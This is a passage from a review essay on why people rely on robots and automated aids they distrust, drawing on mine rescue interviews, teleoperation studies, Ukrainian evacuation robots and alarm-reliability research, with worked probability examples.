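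The difference in trust is itself uncertain. Heron and Lau excluded five people because speech recognition had failed in more than 60% of their exchanges. This is understandable, but the robot's version may have affected how often conversations broke down, so excluding these people could have exaggerated the difference. With all 29 participants included, the estimated difference fell to about 7 points on both scales, roughly half the estimate without them, and a difference of zero became plausible. Some participants also missed their sessions, and their replacements were not randomly assigned to a version. The responsive robot gave more useful guidance as well as more encouragement, so people may have had good reason to trust it more.

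Two larger problems make it hard to separate the effects of trust and need. Participants rated their trust only once, at the end, so the ratings don't measure how much they trusted Misty when they had to use it or when they decided whether to consult it. The tasks also differed in whether Misty had the answer, as well as in whether participants needed it. Misty had the answer only in the first task, so even someone who trusted it completely had less reason to ask for its help with the logs in the second.

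A follow-up study could use the suspect puzzle for both tasks. In the optional version, participants could also look through the security footage themselves, which would take longer than asking Misty. Half would start with this version, and everyone would rate their trust in Misty before each puzzle. If people with low ratings asked as many questions as the others when Misty was their only source, but fewer when they had the footage, they probably relied on Misty as their only source because they needed to.

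## How do people in dangerous work handle systems they distrust but need?

In the experiments described so far, people lost points and time when a robot failed, but in a burning mine or on a battlefield they can die. Some people who do such work refuse to use a machine they doubt or let it do only part of the job, while others send it out half expecting to lose it. The researchers and journalists who describe this work do not use the term "trust necessity", and they often record what people did with a machine without asking whether those people trusted it.

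### Mine rescuers and the one-percent failure

After a fire or explosion underground, rescuers set up a base in fresh air and send teams forward with breathing apparatus, gas detectors and lifelines. Without a robot, someone has to walk in to find out whether the roof is stable and the air is breathable. In *Underground mine rescue robotic systems*, Bakzadeh, Alhaj-Bedar and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts what information they would want from a robot that went in first and how much control they would want over it.

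The ten participants included trainers, engineers, a safety officer and a manager who sells rescue equipment. Seven had taken part in a real mine emergency, which only an estimated 15% of certified rescuers have done. The researchers chose the first participant for convenience and found the rest through participants' recommendations. They interviewed each person for about an hour and sorted the answers into six themes, one of which was trust and reliability.

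One participant said, "I don't trust anything electronic", and said of failures, "If it only happens one percent of the time, that's not acceptable". Other published comments include "we've never been successful with a robot yet" and a complaint that a tethered robot worked so badly the team had to go around it.

Bakzadeh and colleagues trace this distrust to past mine disasters. At the Sago mine in West Virginia in 2006, they write, a robot called Wolverine V2 lost power within the first 40 feet after its tether tangled. One operator could not both drive a Wolverine and keep track of its location. At Crandall Canyon in Utah in 2007, a robot supplied by the US Department of Defense failed because dust interfered with its sensors and the ground was unstable. At Beaconsfield in Tasmania in 2006, the tunnels were too tight and irregular for rescuers to use a robot. These failures could well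 explain the distrust, but the researchers do not say whether any of the ten had worked at those mines.

On this account, distrust did not keep a robot out of any of the three mines. Rescuers used robots at Sago and Crandall Canyon, and at Beaconsfield the obstacle was lack of space. But the interviewees refused to hand over certain functions. One put it as "data—yes, decision-making—no". Another wanted to control the robot's actions "unless I'm desperate", which comes close to describing forced reliance.

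Rescuers are often not desperate enough to rely on a robot they distrust, because they can go in themselves, which they know well how to do. Going in is dangerous, but waiting for a slow robot can also harm whoever is trapped. One participant who complained about how slowly robots move said, "I've got to put boots on the ground".

Whether a rescuer is being reasonable in rejecting a one-percent failure rate, when people on foot make mistakes too, depends largely on what fails one percent of the time, which the published quotation doesn't specify. If it is one mission in a hundred, the robot would be far more dependable than anything in the disasters above. If it is one gas reading in a hundred, a robot that sent a reading every 15 minutes for 96 hours would send about four wrong ones out of 384. A team that took off its breathing apparatus because of a wrong reading could die.

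Participants also described what might persuade them: trials in dust and smoke, evidence that the robot's readings had been accurate, and a way to override it. One thought there was no need to keep verifying a robot after it had completed a successful mission. Participants were describing a future robot, so the study cannot show whether rescuers would use one that met all these conditions.

### Working through a machine that responds late

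A mine rescuer can sometimes leave the robot behind, but someone who repairs a reactor or a seabed cable has to work through a machine. Some of these machines respond late. If the signal takes two seconds, the operator may not see the robot losing its grip until it has dropped the object. The longer the delay, the more the robot has to do without anyone correcting it.

Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 expert operators of remote manipulators for *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*. Four worked in the nuclear industry, three underwater, three in bomb disposal and three in surgery. The nuclear operators and surgeons all said they needed near-real-time control. Some said they would refuse to use a delayed system because they could not be confident it would behave as expected.

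That clearly expresses distrust, but the operators were guessing about themselves, since none of them noticed any delay when controlling their systems directly. They are also in a good position to refuse, because engineers removed the delay from the nuclear systems during development and the operators do most of their tasks without time pressure. Even surgeons have accepted some delay when distance required it. In the first transatlantic operation, between New York and Strasbourg, the delay averaged 0.155 seconds, and surgeons put the limit of safety at 0.33 seconds.

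Operators who could not avoid a delay put up with more:

| Delay | Situation | What operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 s | Nuclear arm shown as a virtual model | Used the model only for large movements through empty space, ready to press the emergency stop |
| Up to 1–2 s | Bomb-disposal robot on a wireless link | Accepted the delay when they could not use a cable |
| 1–2 s | Underwater vehicle on an optical link | Steered it directly, but found handling objects difficult |
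| About 2 s | Underwater vehicle with a fault | Carried on with their usual maintenance after some practice |
| Up to 1 min | Underwater vehicle on an acoustic link | Sent only safety checks and high-level commands |

When the delay was a minute, operators handed over most of the task because they could only tell the vehicle what to achieve. With a two-second delay, the underwater operators kept control and slowed down. The nuclear operators thought they would do much the same, making a small movement, waiting to see the result and then moving again. Operators with time to spare can therefore avoid handing over more of the task.

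Nuclear operators also divide a job between themselves and the machine. They let the robot arm follow a pre-programmed path close to its target, but take over before it touches anything. One operator explained that a person has to feel whether a nut is going on straight. A second person also reviews each programmed movement before anyone uses it.

A bomb-disposal operator described a cruder solution. When a robot pulls open a car door, its grip can slip, and if there is a delay, the operator notices too late. The fix was to tape and zip-tie a crowbar to the robot and hook the door open, so that opening it didn't depend on the grip.

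The faulty underwater vehicle is the closest of these cases to trust necessity. Its operators knew about the fault but used the vehicle anyway, and they still managed to replace components and join connectors. But they may not have distrusted it much, because they understood the fault and could allow for it. A vehicle that sometimes failed to respond to commands for no apparent reason would have been harder to work with, even if it usually responded faster.

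Louca and colleagues conclude that operators trust their machines enough to do the job even with delays like these. But they define trust as a willingness to rely on a system out of confidence in it, and they treat operators' use of their robots as demonstrating trust. That inference is weak if only a robot can do the job. The operators' precautions suggest that they trusted particular functions and took care not to depend on the rest.

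### Robots that carry the wounded

Evacuating wounded soldiers in Ukraine combines the difficulties of both jobs. The route is deadly for rescuers, and the robot may lose its signal. Drones make almost any movement dangerous for ten kilometres or more behind the front. Olena Ivanenko, a military medic, told the news agency AFP in 2025 that she had heard wounded soldiers less than a kilometre away over the radio and could do nothing for them. Her account appears in The Standard's *How Ukrainian soldiers use robots to evacuate wounded colleagues*.

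Armoured vehicles are a poor alternative. Kostiantyn Humeniuk, chief surgeon of Ukraine's medical forces, calls evacuation with them "practically impossible" in The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine*. *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both* (Mukhina, 2026) reports an 80% shortage of armoured vehicles for medical evacuation, although the company has an interest in selling more of them.

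Otherwise, soldiers can walk, if they are able to, or wait. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) mentions soldiers who had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Ivanenko's unit uses aerial drones to send stranded soldiers medicine, including filled syringes, and tells them remotely how to give the injections.

Some soldiers are blunt about the robots' failures. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) quotes a serviceman who asks how often a robot is hit on the way back with a wounded person aboard, "leaving only fragments of a body". He suggests that perhaps most often, robots never arrive. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites an officer who says that in some conditions they fail to reach their destination four times out of five. In Asia Times, Eugene, who leads a robot team, credits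 luck for one robot's survival, saying, "If they ran 100 missions like that, 95 would fail". The next night his team sent out a robot and rescued a wounded man and another soldier.

Other crews report far fewer losses. A company commander quoted in The Strategist had lost two robots in 60 missions. Both sets of figures can be right, because a robot that gets stuck or turns back has failed without being destroyed, and because terrain and enemy activity vary by location.

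The clearest evidence that people use evacuation robots out of need comes from Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, which quotes a description of them as a solution "used only when there is nothing else". The reason given is that they average only 5 to 10 kilometres per hour. In one evacuation Mezha describes, the robot's wheel got stuck in a hole on the last stretch, and the crew feared that the wounded man would be left alone in an open field. The robot got out, and doctors saved the man's leg.

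In other units, robots have become the normal way to evacuate casualties. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports using them for all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead, according to Bidochko.

### Why send a robot that will probably fail?

Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed or stopped the first six robots sent to him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. Bidochko considers the losses justifiable because the alternative was repeatedly sending rescue teams through the same terrain. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that destroying a robot does not kill its operator.

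If each robot had a one-in-five chance of reaching the soldier, the chance that at least one of seven would get there would be 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%. This assumes the attempts are independent, which is optimistic if the enemy is watching the route. Still, a commander could reasonably expect the effort to succeed while expecting each robot to fail.

Once the wounded soldier is aboard, a robot's failure can kill him. A robot operator with the call sign Magician told AFP that his robot had hit a mine while carrying a wounded man. "For five minutes, that person's death was on my conscience," he said. Then he saw a figure crawling to safety through the smoke. His team sent a second robot, which took hours to carry the man out.

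Crews therefore take the most care on the return trip. They avoid daylight, when drones can easily spot a moving robot, and use several communication links at once in case one fails. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads a project that supplies ground robots to the army, told The Strategist that evacuations also need artillery and decoy manoeuvres to distract the enemy.

They also have to decide how to carry the casualty. Andriy Kushnerov, who commands a robot platoon, told LB.ua that an enclosed capsule offers protection but can be hard to escape if something goes wrong. Magician's passenger survived because he could crawl away, but a man under drone attack might prefer the capsule.

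The trip is still dangerous despite these precautions. Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* reports that Russian forces now target evacuation robots with drones and artillery, and a Ukrainian commander told DW that the enemy was "hunting" ground robots. Robots can also fail without being attacked. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*, reports that two passing cyclists had to pull a robot out of the mud with a rope.

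The army nevertheless uses robots more and more. Ukrainian forces ran 31,398 ground-robot missions of all kinds in October 2026, Mukhina reports. The Third Army Corps says its robots evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers in its first year, Kohanets reports in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers*. It is hard to judge from this figure how dangerous the journey is without knowing how many people died on the way or were never reached by a robot. Military units and manufacturers also have good reasons to publicise their successes.

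These accounts don't all show distrust. The serviceman in LB.ua plainly doubts the robots, but Magician expresses fear and guilt, and an officer who gives a high failure rate may simply be well informed. All of them are also talking about a robot that will carry someone else. None of these reports records what a wounded soldier thought of the robot before getting on.

### When an order makes people use the system

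A wounded soldier may have to rely on a robot both because he physically needs it and because of an order. Militarnyi's *UGV Armored Pod Rescued Wounded Soldier During Evacuation at Frontline* describes an infantryman who could not move by himself and whom nobody could reach by the usual means. His commanders sent a robot. A drone hit it about four kilometres into the return trip, but the armoured pod saved him. He could hardly have refused the robot, and he would have had no other way back even if his commanders had given a different order.

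An employer can also make people use a system when they could do the job without it. For example, a hospital might install software that shows a warning before a doctor can prescribe certain drugs. If she can override the warning, she has to look at it but doesn't have to follow it. She depends on the software more if she must justify every override, and even more if she can't override it.

Power-grid operators may one day face a similar requirement. They have to plan for the sudden loss of any single piece of equipment, and they now rely on set procedures and their own experience. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested a prototype that uses a neural network to recommend actions. They had one pilot participant, and no employer required anyone to use the prototype, so the study is not evidence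 of how staff behave when ordered to use such a tool. The researchers also list reasons people resist these tools, including extra work during the changeover, loss of autonomy and lack of trust in the machine's conclusions.

Their methods would be useful for studying what happens when an employer orders operators to follow the recommendations, though. The researchers recorded how long the operator took, how many changes they made to the grid and how far the equipment ended up outside its limits. They measured trust with a questionnaire after each trial, and used variation in the time between heartbeats as a sign of mental workload. Under such an order, the time operators took could help show whether they had checked each recommendation before following it.

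The difference between an order and a physical need matters most to someone who wants to work around the system. A grid operator who distrusts a compulsory recommender could work out the answer herself, then open the recommendation to satisfy her employer. She could also complain, and her manager could quickly withdraw the order. A pilot whose vehicle is on the seabed gains nothing by pretending to use it. But he can change how he uses it without anyone's permission, as the operators with the two-second fault did. An employer who makes a system compulsory may also forbid the checking that would make it tolerable to someone who doubts it.

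### Who gets to test the system first?

Unlike most people in this section, the operators Louca and colleagues interviewed could get to know a machine before much depended on it. They wanted to test systems first in software, then on a physical mock-up and finally on the job. Above all, most wanted a thorough engineering understanding of what the system could and could not do. They also valued many hours of operation with few faults more than practice in particular techniques.

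Surgeons were the exception. They wanted to know a system's limits but were content to leave the engineering to the supplier, whose experts often help with a new system and deal with faults. Their confidence in the robot therefore depends partly on their confidence in the supplier. This works as long as an expert is available, which is more likely in a hospital than in a mine.

Mine rescuers have the opposite problem. They can drive a robot through smoke in a training tunnel, but real disasters are so rare that it has few chances to build the record they ask for. If rescuers will use a robot only after it has succeeded in a real mission, some team has to use it first without that record. That team will probably be one with no better choice, as in the remark about being desperate.

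In Ukraine, constant use partly makes up for poor testing. Bidochko writes that robots which do well on test ranges often meet their hardest terrain for the first time in combat. But with tens of thousands of missions a month, crews soon learn which routes to avoid and where a model gets stuck or loses its signal, and they modify it. The wounded soldier gets none of this practice and has to depend on what the crew has learned.

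The interviews probably give a skewed picture of how people cope. Louca and colleagues interviewed only people who regularly operate remote machinery, which excluded anyone who had quit because they could not bear to depend on it. The mine rescuers whose time in the industry was recorded had stayed for between 13 and 52 years. The rescuers had also recommended one another, which may have brought in people with similar opinions. People who stayed may have found better ways of living with unreliable equipment than those who left, or may mind it less. Soldiers cannot easily leave, but interviews with them still exclude those who died during an evacuation or while waiting for one.

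*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI and called for more research that follows teams over time in real workplaces. If researchers started following a crew when it first received a robot, they could later find the members who had asked for a transfer.

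## Does forced reliance make the work less safe?

Relying on a distrusted robot can be the safest option available and still be more dangerous than working with the same robot if the team trusted it. A firefighter who needs a robot she distrusts may call it repeatedly, hesitate over its reports, put off helping it or go in to do its job herself. These reactions take time and can put her in danger. But because she doubts the robot, she may also catch its mistakes. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from research on automated aids such as alarms, which people could usually ignore.

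### What distrust costs a team

Repeated calls and checks take time. In the Bristol gas search, people whose robots had gone silent sent more messages and took longer than the others, partly because of the outage itself. In a fire, someone who keeps calling a robot also uses up air and watches the ceiling less closely.

Doubt can also make people slow to act on correct information. If a crew spends a minute deciding whether to believe a robot's report of a gas leak, it loses that minute even if the report is right. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller delay in a laboratory study, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. They asked 36 students to judge quickly whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. In separate sessions, the students had advice that was right 82% of the time, advice that was right 50% of the time, or no advice. With only two possible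 answers, advice that is right half the time is worthless, yet students answered slightly more slowly with it than with none. They may have spent the extra time reading the advice rather than doubting it.

Distrust may also lead people into danger. Webb and Hunt say one reason to use robots in search and rescue is to reduce personal risk, and a firefighter who goes in herself because she doubts the robot loses that protection. If, to use invented figures, her chance of injury is 1% when the robot goes in and 10% when she does, taking its place on one mission in five raises her average risk from 1% to 2.8%. Researchers do not seem to have measured how often distrust leads people to take a robot's place.

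### Less help for a robot that has failed

Robots sometimes need help from the people who depend on them, for example to free a stuck wheel. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, tested whether people are less helpful after a robot fails them. Fifty-four people played two rounds of a computer game in which they and a robot moved boxes out of a house under time pressure. Either partner could carry a light box alone. A medium box slowed a lone carrier to a thirtieth of the usual speed, and a heavy box needed both partners.

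The robot worked properly in both rounds for half the players. For the other half, it failed in the second round, breaking boxes, putting them in the wrong place and collecting them out of order.

| Average, first round → second round | Robot kept working | Robot failed in second round |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (1–5) | 4.15 → 4.02 | 4.15 → 1.44 |
| Time to answer the robot's calls for help | 12.1 s → 7.5 s | 15.0 s → 30.4 s |
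| Player's own calls for help | 6.2 → 6.5 | 7.0 → 4.9 |
| Boxes carried together for each one carried alone | 1.11 → 1.02 | 1.18 → 0.83 |

The groups differed significantly in trust and in how fast they answered the robot, but not in the other two measures. These players' trust averaged 1.44 on a five-point scale, so most of them almost certainly distrusted the robot. Even so, they carried about five boxes with it for every six they carried alone.

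The slower answers may have been sensible. Some of the failing robot's calls were for boxes that were out of order, and a player who helped could end up with a broken box. Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that players may have changed their behaviour to be more efficient. Response times also varied so much (standard deviation 39.7 seconds) that a few very slow players could account for much of the increase.

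In a real emergency, slow help could make a bad partnership worse. The National Academies committee notes that making some sacrifice to help a teammate strengthens trust between people. A robot will not resent a slow response, but it gets less done while it waits for someone to free its wheel, and people who do not know why it is late may trust it even less.

### When does distrust catch mistakes?

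Distrust can make work safer if it leads people to check. In a hypothetical example, a robot searches 12 rooms and reports that all are clear. Each report has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, so the expected number of errors is 12 × 0.1 = 1.2. A firefighter who trusts the robot completely will not recheck any rooms. One who distrusts it and has 12 minutes to spare can recheck 6 rooms at 2 minutes each. If her checks never fail, the 6 unchecked rooms leave 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 expected errors.

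Now suppose the robot flags 4 rooms as doubtful, and these rooms account for three quarters of the expected errors, or 0.9 errors. Rechecking them takes 8 minutes and leaves 0.3 expected errors. She can use the other 4 minutes to check two more rooms, which lowers the total to 0.225.

| What she rechecks | Time | Expected errors left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 min | 1.2 | 72% |
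| Any 6 rooms, without flags | 12 min | 0.6 | 47% |
| The 4 flagged rooms | 8 min | 0.3 | 26% |
| The 4 flagged rooms and 2 others | 12 min | 0.225 | 20% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that an error in one room does not make an error in another more likely and that the unflagged rooms are equally risky.

If she has no time to check the robot's work, all 1.2 expected errors remain, however much she distrusts it. The same is true if she has time but only the robot carries a gas sensor. Distrust therefore protects her only when she has the time and means to check. Her check must also catch what the robot missed, which it may not do if her own meter fails in the same conditions as the robot's sensor. The National Academies committee cites a similar point, that trust calibration does not matter when a person and a machine perform well and badly on the same cases.

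She also needs to trust the flags. If she thinks they don't reliably mark the doubtful reports, she may check 6 rooms at random and leave twice as many errors as she would by checking only the flagged ones.

Even when checking is possible, it can cost more than it is worth. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, sets out a rule for alarms that Yang proposed. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is genuine, checking it first is better than simply obeying it when:

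(1 − *p*) × loss from obeying a false alarm > cost of checking

Checking is better than ignoring the alarm when:

*p* × loss from ignoring a genuine alarm > cost of checking

Each loss is the difference in value between the right response and the wrong one. If both losses are 2 and the penalty for checking is 0.5, she should check whenever *p* is between 0.25 and 0.75. If time is so short that the penalty rises to 1, checking is never worthwhile, whatever the value of *p*. She should then obey alarms that are probably genuine and ignore the rest, even though she will sometimes be wrong.

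People check more when an aid is less reliable. Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. Once fewer than about 70% of alarms were correct, people checked them more often than they obeyed them without checking. The threshold was about 60% when the aid gave no alarm. These figures are rough because only three studies reported how often people checked alarms, and only two reported how often they checked when there was no alarm. All 22 studies let people follow the aid, ignore it or check it, so they cannot show what people do when checking is impossible.

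The shape experiment gives some evidence that people who doubt an aid catch more of its errors. When the advice was wrong, students were more accurate with the aid that was right half the time than with the one that was right 82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think the better aid made students complacent, so they neglected the shape itself. The result may understate the danger of trusting a good aid, because the researchers excluded four people who got most of the difficult shapes wrong when the better aid misled them. The researchers took these errors as a sign of inattention, but the four may just have been following the aid.

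The useless aid did not significantly lower students' overall accuracy, probably because they could always see the shape. In a second experiment, when the researchers switched between the aids at random, wrong advice made decisions less efficient whichever aid gave it, perhaps because students could not keep track of which aid to doubt.

### Is an unreliable aid worse than none?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be for people to do better with it than without it. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each one by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance. A line fitted to these scores crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Zhang and colleagues still cited a threshold of 70–75% in 2025.

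Later work makes this threshold look much less certain. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know how accurate a system needed to be if it warned air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. They used the size of each effect rather than its statistical significance, and dropped studies without a suitable comparison. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies put the threshold at 65%, but with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

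Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from one research group that used similar flying tasks. Without those two studies, there would have been no threshold to estimate. In another study, an aid that was only 67% reliable greatly improved people's performance in a visual search.

The threshold should also depend on how well people do on their own. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a model in which relying on an aid improves the team's results when the aid outperforms the unaided person. Both reviews used only studies in which people could see all the information the aid had. A firefighter who has not entered a room may have only the robot's report. If she must choose between two doors and knows nothing about either, following a robot that is right 60% of the time is still better than tossing a coin.

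A system's measured reliability depends on which cases researchers count. Rein and colleagues found that the air traffic warning system was more than 65% reliable when they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, but less than 65% reliable when they counted none of them. A search robot could likewise seem very reliable if it correctly reported hundreds of empty rooms as empty.

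According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, busy people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has dropped below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it. One reason is that ignoring the aid means doing its work as well as their own. In Schuler's drone simulations, participants accepted more mistakes in detecting threats to give more attention to a second task. This resembles forced reliance in that people use the aid because they are short of attention, whether or not they trust it.

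### Do false alarms do more harm than missed ones?

Two aids can be equally reliable but fail in opposite ways. In a 2007 flight experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, included in Rein and colleagues' review, two aids were each right 60% of the time. One caught every problem but also raised an alarm in 80% of the cases without a problem. The other never raised a false alarm but missed 80% of the problems.

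The aid that gave false alarms made performance worse than having no aid, by more than two standard deviations on both measures. With the aid that missed problems, performance was about one standard deviation worse on one measure and slightly better on the other, but neither difference was statistically significant.

However, a similar experiment in the review, with aids that were 64% reliable, found no consistent difference between the two kinds of error. Across all the studies that reported false alarm rates, performance was somewhat worse when aids gave more false alarms, but the relationship reversed when Rein and colleagues removed four extreme results. Neither trend was statistically significant.

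The effect on how people respond is clearer. In Schuler's pooled data, for every drop of ten percentage points in the share of alarms that were genuine, people obeyed alarms without checking about seven percentage points less often. Some researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect, although its measured strength varies between studies. Missed problems can affect behaviour even more. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey that Schuler describes, it took a drop from 90% to 70% in the share of genuine alarms to make people obey them without checking about 25% less often. A drop from 98% to 93% in the aid's accuracy when it was silent had a similar effect.

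When threats are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false, even if the detector stays the same. One of the aids in Schuler's experiment detected 80% of threats and raised a false alarm in 40% of the trials without one. With 10 threats in 100 trials, it raised 8 correct alarms and 36 false ones, so only 18% of its alarms were genuine. With 50 threats, 67% were genuine. When threats were rare, there was no threat in 96% of the trials where the aid stayed silent, so a person would have had good reason to doubt its alarms but trust its silence. Schuler reports that participants adjusted separately to alarms and silence.

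When people can't replace a detector, its false alarms are dangerous mainly because they can slow the response to a real one. After five false gas alarms from a robot, a firefighter may finish what she is doing before she reacts to the sixth. If she can check her own meter in a few seconds, she loses little by doubting the robot. But if only the robot can detect the gas, she must either keep abandoning her work for false alarms or risk an explosion.

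### A simulation in which people trusted the worst robots most

In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) used a computer to simulate five people and five robots working for the equivalent of about 33 hours, and ran each scenario 50 times. The team that trusted its robots least was the most productive, and the team with the least reliable robots trusted them most. These results seem to contradict the usual advice about trust, but the study had no human participants.

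| | "Unreliable Robot" scenario | "Trust Recovery" scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reliability (set in advance) | 40% | 90% |
| Robot transparency (set in advance) | 30% | 80% |
| Trust at the start (set in advance, 0–100) | 70 | 20 |
| Trust at the end | 73.2 | 38.2 |
| Tasks that succeeded | 33.4% | 63.8% |
| Tasks completed per 1,000 agent-minutes | 2.15 | 4.29 |

The order of the trust scores comes largely from the starting values. Kalluri started the simulated people with poor robots at 50 points more trust than those with good robots. By the end, the gap had shrunk to 35 points, because trust rose by about 18 points with the good robots and by only 3 with the poor ones. Trust was therefore moving closer to matching the robots' quality, and when Kalluri varied only reliability, better robots produced higher trust.

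Trust rose even though about two tasks failed for every one that succeeded. Kalluri made each failure count for 1.5 times as much as a success, so if trust had depended only on results, losses should have been roughly three times as large as gains. They were only 0.55 times as large. Something else must have added trust, most likely the status messages that the robots sent to people nearby, since more frequent messages raised trust in the simulation.

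The least trusting team in Kalluri's simulation was productive because it had the best robots. When Kalluri varied one setting at a time, reliability accounted for 93% of the variation in task success and transparency for 3%. Kalluri suggests that greater transparency let this team work well because people could verify what the robots did. That idea is reasonable for real teams, but the simulation does not support it, because none of its repeated steps has a person checking a robot's work.

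Kalluri also reports that people with unreliable robots were busy 100% of the time, and takes this as a sign that they kept working with the robots. This is weak evidence about forced reliance, because people and robots were busy more than 99% of the time in every scenario.

Kalluri compared the simulation with a review of real experiments. The simulation matched the strength of four of the eight influences on trust, but it failed to reproduce the finding that people lose more trust from failures than they gain from successes. Kalluri interprets this mismatch as a discovery about when trust can keep growing, but it could equally mean that trust grows too easily in the model. Either way, the high trust in the simulation's unreliable robots is not evidence that real people would come to trust a robot that fails most of the time, and players in the box-moving game lost trust instead.

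### Would people be safer with a choice?

None of the experiments cited here compares forced with voluntary reliance on equally reliable robots. Heron and Lau's pilot study included both kinds of reliance, but in two different tasks. Kargarnovin and colleagues found that researchers who study people working with AI most often examine performance and trust, so they have often measured the relevant outcomes without making this comparison.

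The box-moving game comes closest. The same robot helped with heavy boxes, which players could not move alone, and with medium boxes, which they could. Centeio Jorge and colleagues recorded the box type for each action but did not report results by type. Their data are public, so another researcher could check whether, after the robot failed, players answered calls about heavy boxes faster than calls about medium ones.

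Even that would be an imperfect test. Carrying a medium box alone was so slow that players hardly had a free choice, and they could leave heavy boxes behind because every box earned the same ten points. The robot was also set to break four of the eight medium boxes and two of the five heavy ones, so it was slightly less reliable with medium boxes.

Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much danger comes from being forced to use a robot and how much comes from the robot being unreliable. Compulsion might even make the work safer if the robot is good, because people who are free to refuse its help will sometimes do worse without it. McCarley (2020) found that people used a fairly accurate detection aid so little that they performed much less efficiently with it than pairs of people working together.

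Suppose a firefighter working alone misses 15% of gas leaks, a robot misses 5%, and half of all crews refuse to use the robot. Crews then miss 10% of leaks on average, and ordering all of them to use the robot would cut that to 5%. If the robot instead missed 25%, the same order would raise the average from 20% to 25%. These figures are invented and assume that nobody checks the robot's work. Checking could reduce the harm from the worse robot if crews had time for it.

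Accident records would not settle whether forced reliance makes the work less safe. Crews are most likely to be forced to rely on a robot where it is too dangerous for people to go, so their missions could have more casualties than others even if the robot made every one of them safer. A fair comparison would need equally dangerous missions and equally reliable robots, with only some of the crews free to refuse to use the robot.

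## What can designers and commanders do when reliance cannot be avoided?

Designers and commanders can improve the robot, change what people believe about it, arrange the task so that less trust is necessary, or give people a better alternative. These remedies work differently, as the valve example shows. The trapped firefighter estimated that the robot had a 0.4 chance of success, and each failure added a loss of 80. Relying on the robot was worth −13 to her, compared with −30 for working alone.

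| Remedy | Change in the figures | Value of her best option |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | −13 |
| Improve the robot | Its chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 23 |
| Let her steer it at the valve | A failure no longer costs an extra 80 | 35 |
| Station a colleague nearby | Her best alternative rises from −30 to 10 | 10 |
| Raise her trust | None | −13 |

These changes are invented, so the table does not rank the remedies. It does show that raising her trust gains nothing if she is already making the best choice. Raising it would help if she had wrongly put the robot's chance at 0.2, because she would otherwise go to the valve alone and be 17 points worse off. But if the exit were open and someone had convinced her that the chance was 0.6, she would use the robot when she should withdraw, and lose 13 points.

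### Making the robot more dependable

The most direct remedy is a robot that fails less often. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, propose that people and robots look for hazards together before a mission. A red team lists what could happen after each of the robot's actions, challenges the assumptions behind those actions and asks what the robot's model of the world leaves out. The other side then revises the model, and the two sides repeat the process.

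The researchers tried this on eight imagined settings, from a lunar habitat to a house with children and pets. For a team of Mars robots, they tested the resulting models on 200 planning tasks and found that the benefit levelled off after about six rounds. However, a scripted chatbot asked the questions, ChatGPT answered them, and one of the researchers picked a few of the suggestions each time. Rescuers who know a particular mine or building might find different hazards.

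When designers cannot eliminate a robot's failures, they can have it warn people about them. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021), 32 people took batteries apart with a virtual robot. Accurate spoken feedback preserved trust when people had reason to expect a failure, but made no difference when the robot was reliable. Warnings may therefore be most useful from robots that people would rather not depend on.

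### Enough trust for the task

A commander may not need to restore trust fully. In *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023) describe "satisficing" trust, the minimum level acceptable for the mission to continue. They imagine teammates moving up and down a ladder of trust as they learn about each other. Teammates can carry out a task effectively once their estimates of each other's capability, predictability and integrity reach the rung it requires. As a working hypothesis, they assume that the least trusted member limits trust in the whole team, but a task for two teammates depends only on those two.

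The level of trust required can also change during a task. Under variable autonomy, control can pass between robot and human. A pilot who takes over steering a drone still has to trust its motors and camera, but no longer its choice of route. Hunt and colleagues also give a moral reason for keeping people in control. They doubt that engineers can program a robot with the values behind some decisions. For example, a team may have the goal of defusing a bomb and a legal principle of doing so without loss of life, but someone may still have to decide whether to risk one life to save many.

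Webb and Hunt build these ideas into a framework for managing trust before, during and after a mission. Their brief examples include an unreliable drone flying near civilians. The other details of the case here are invented to show how the stages would work.

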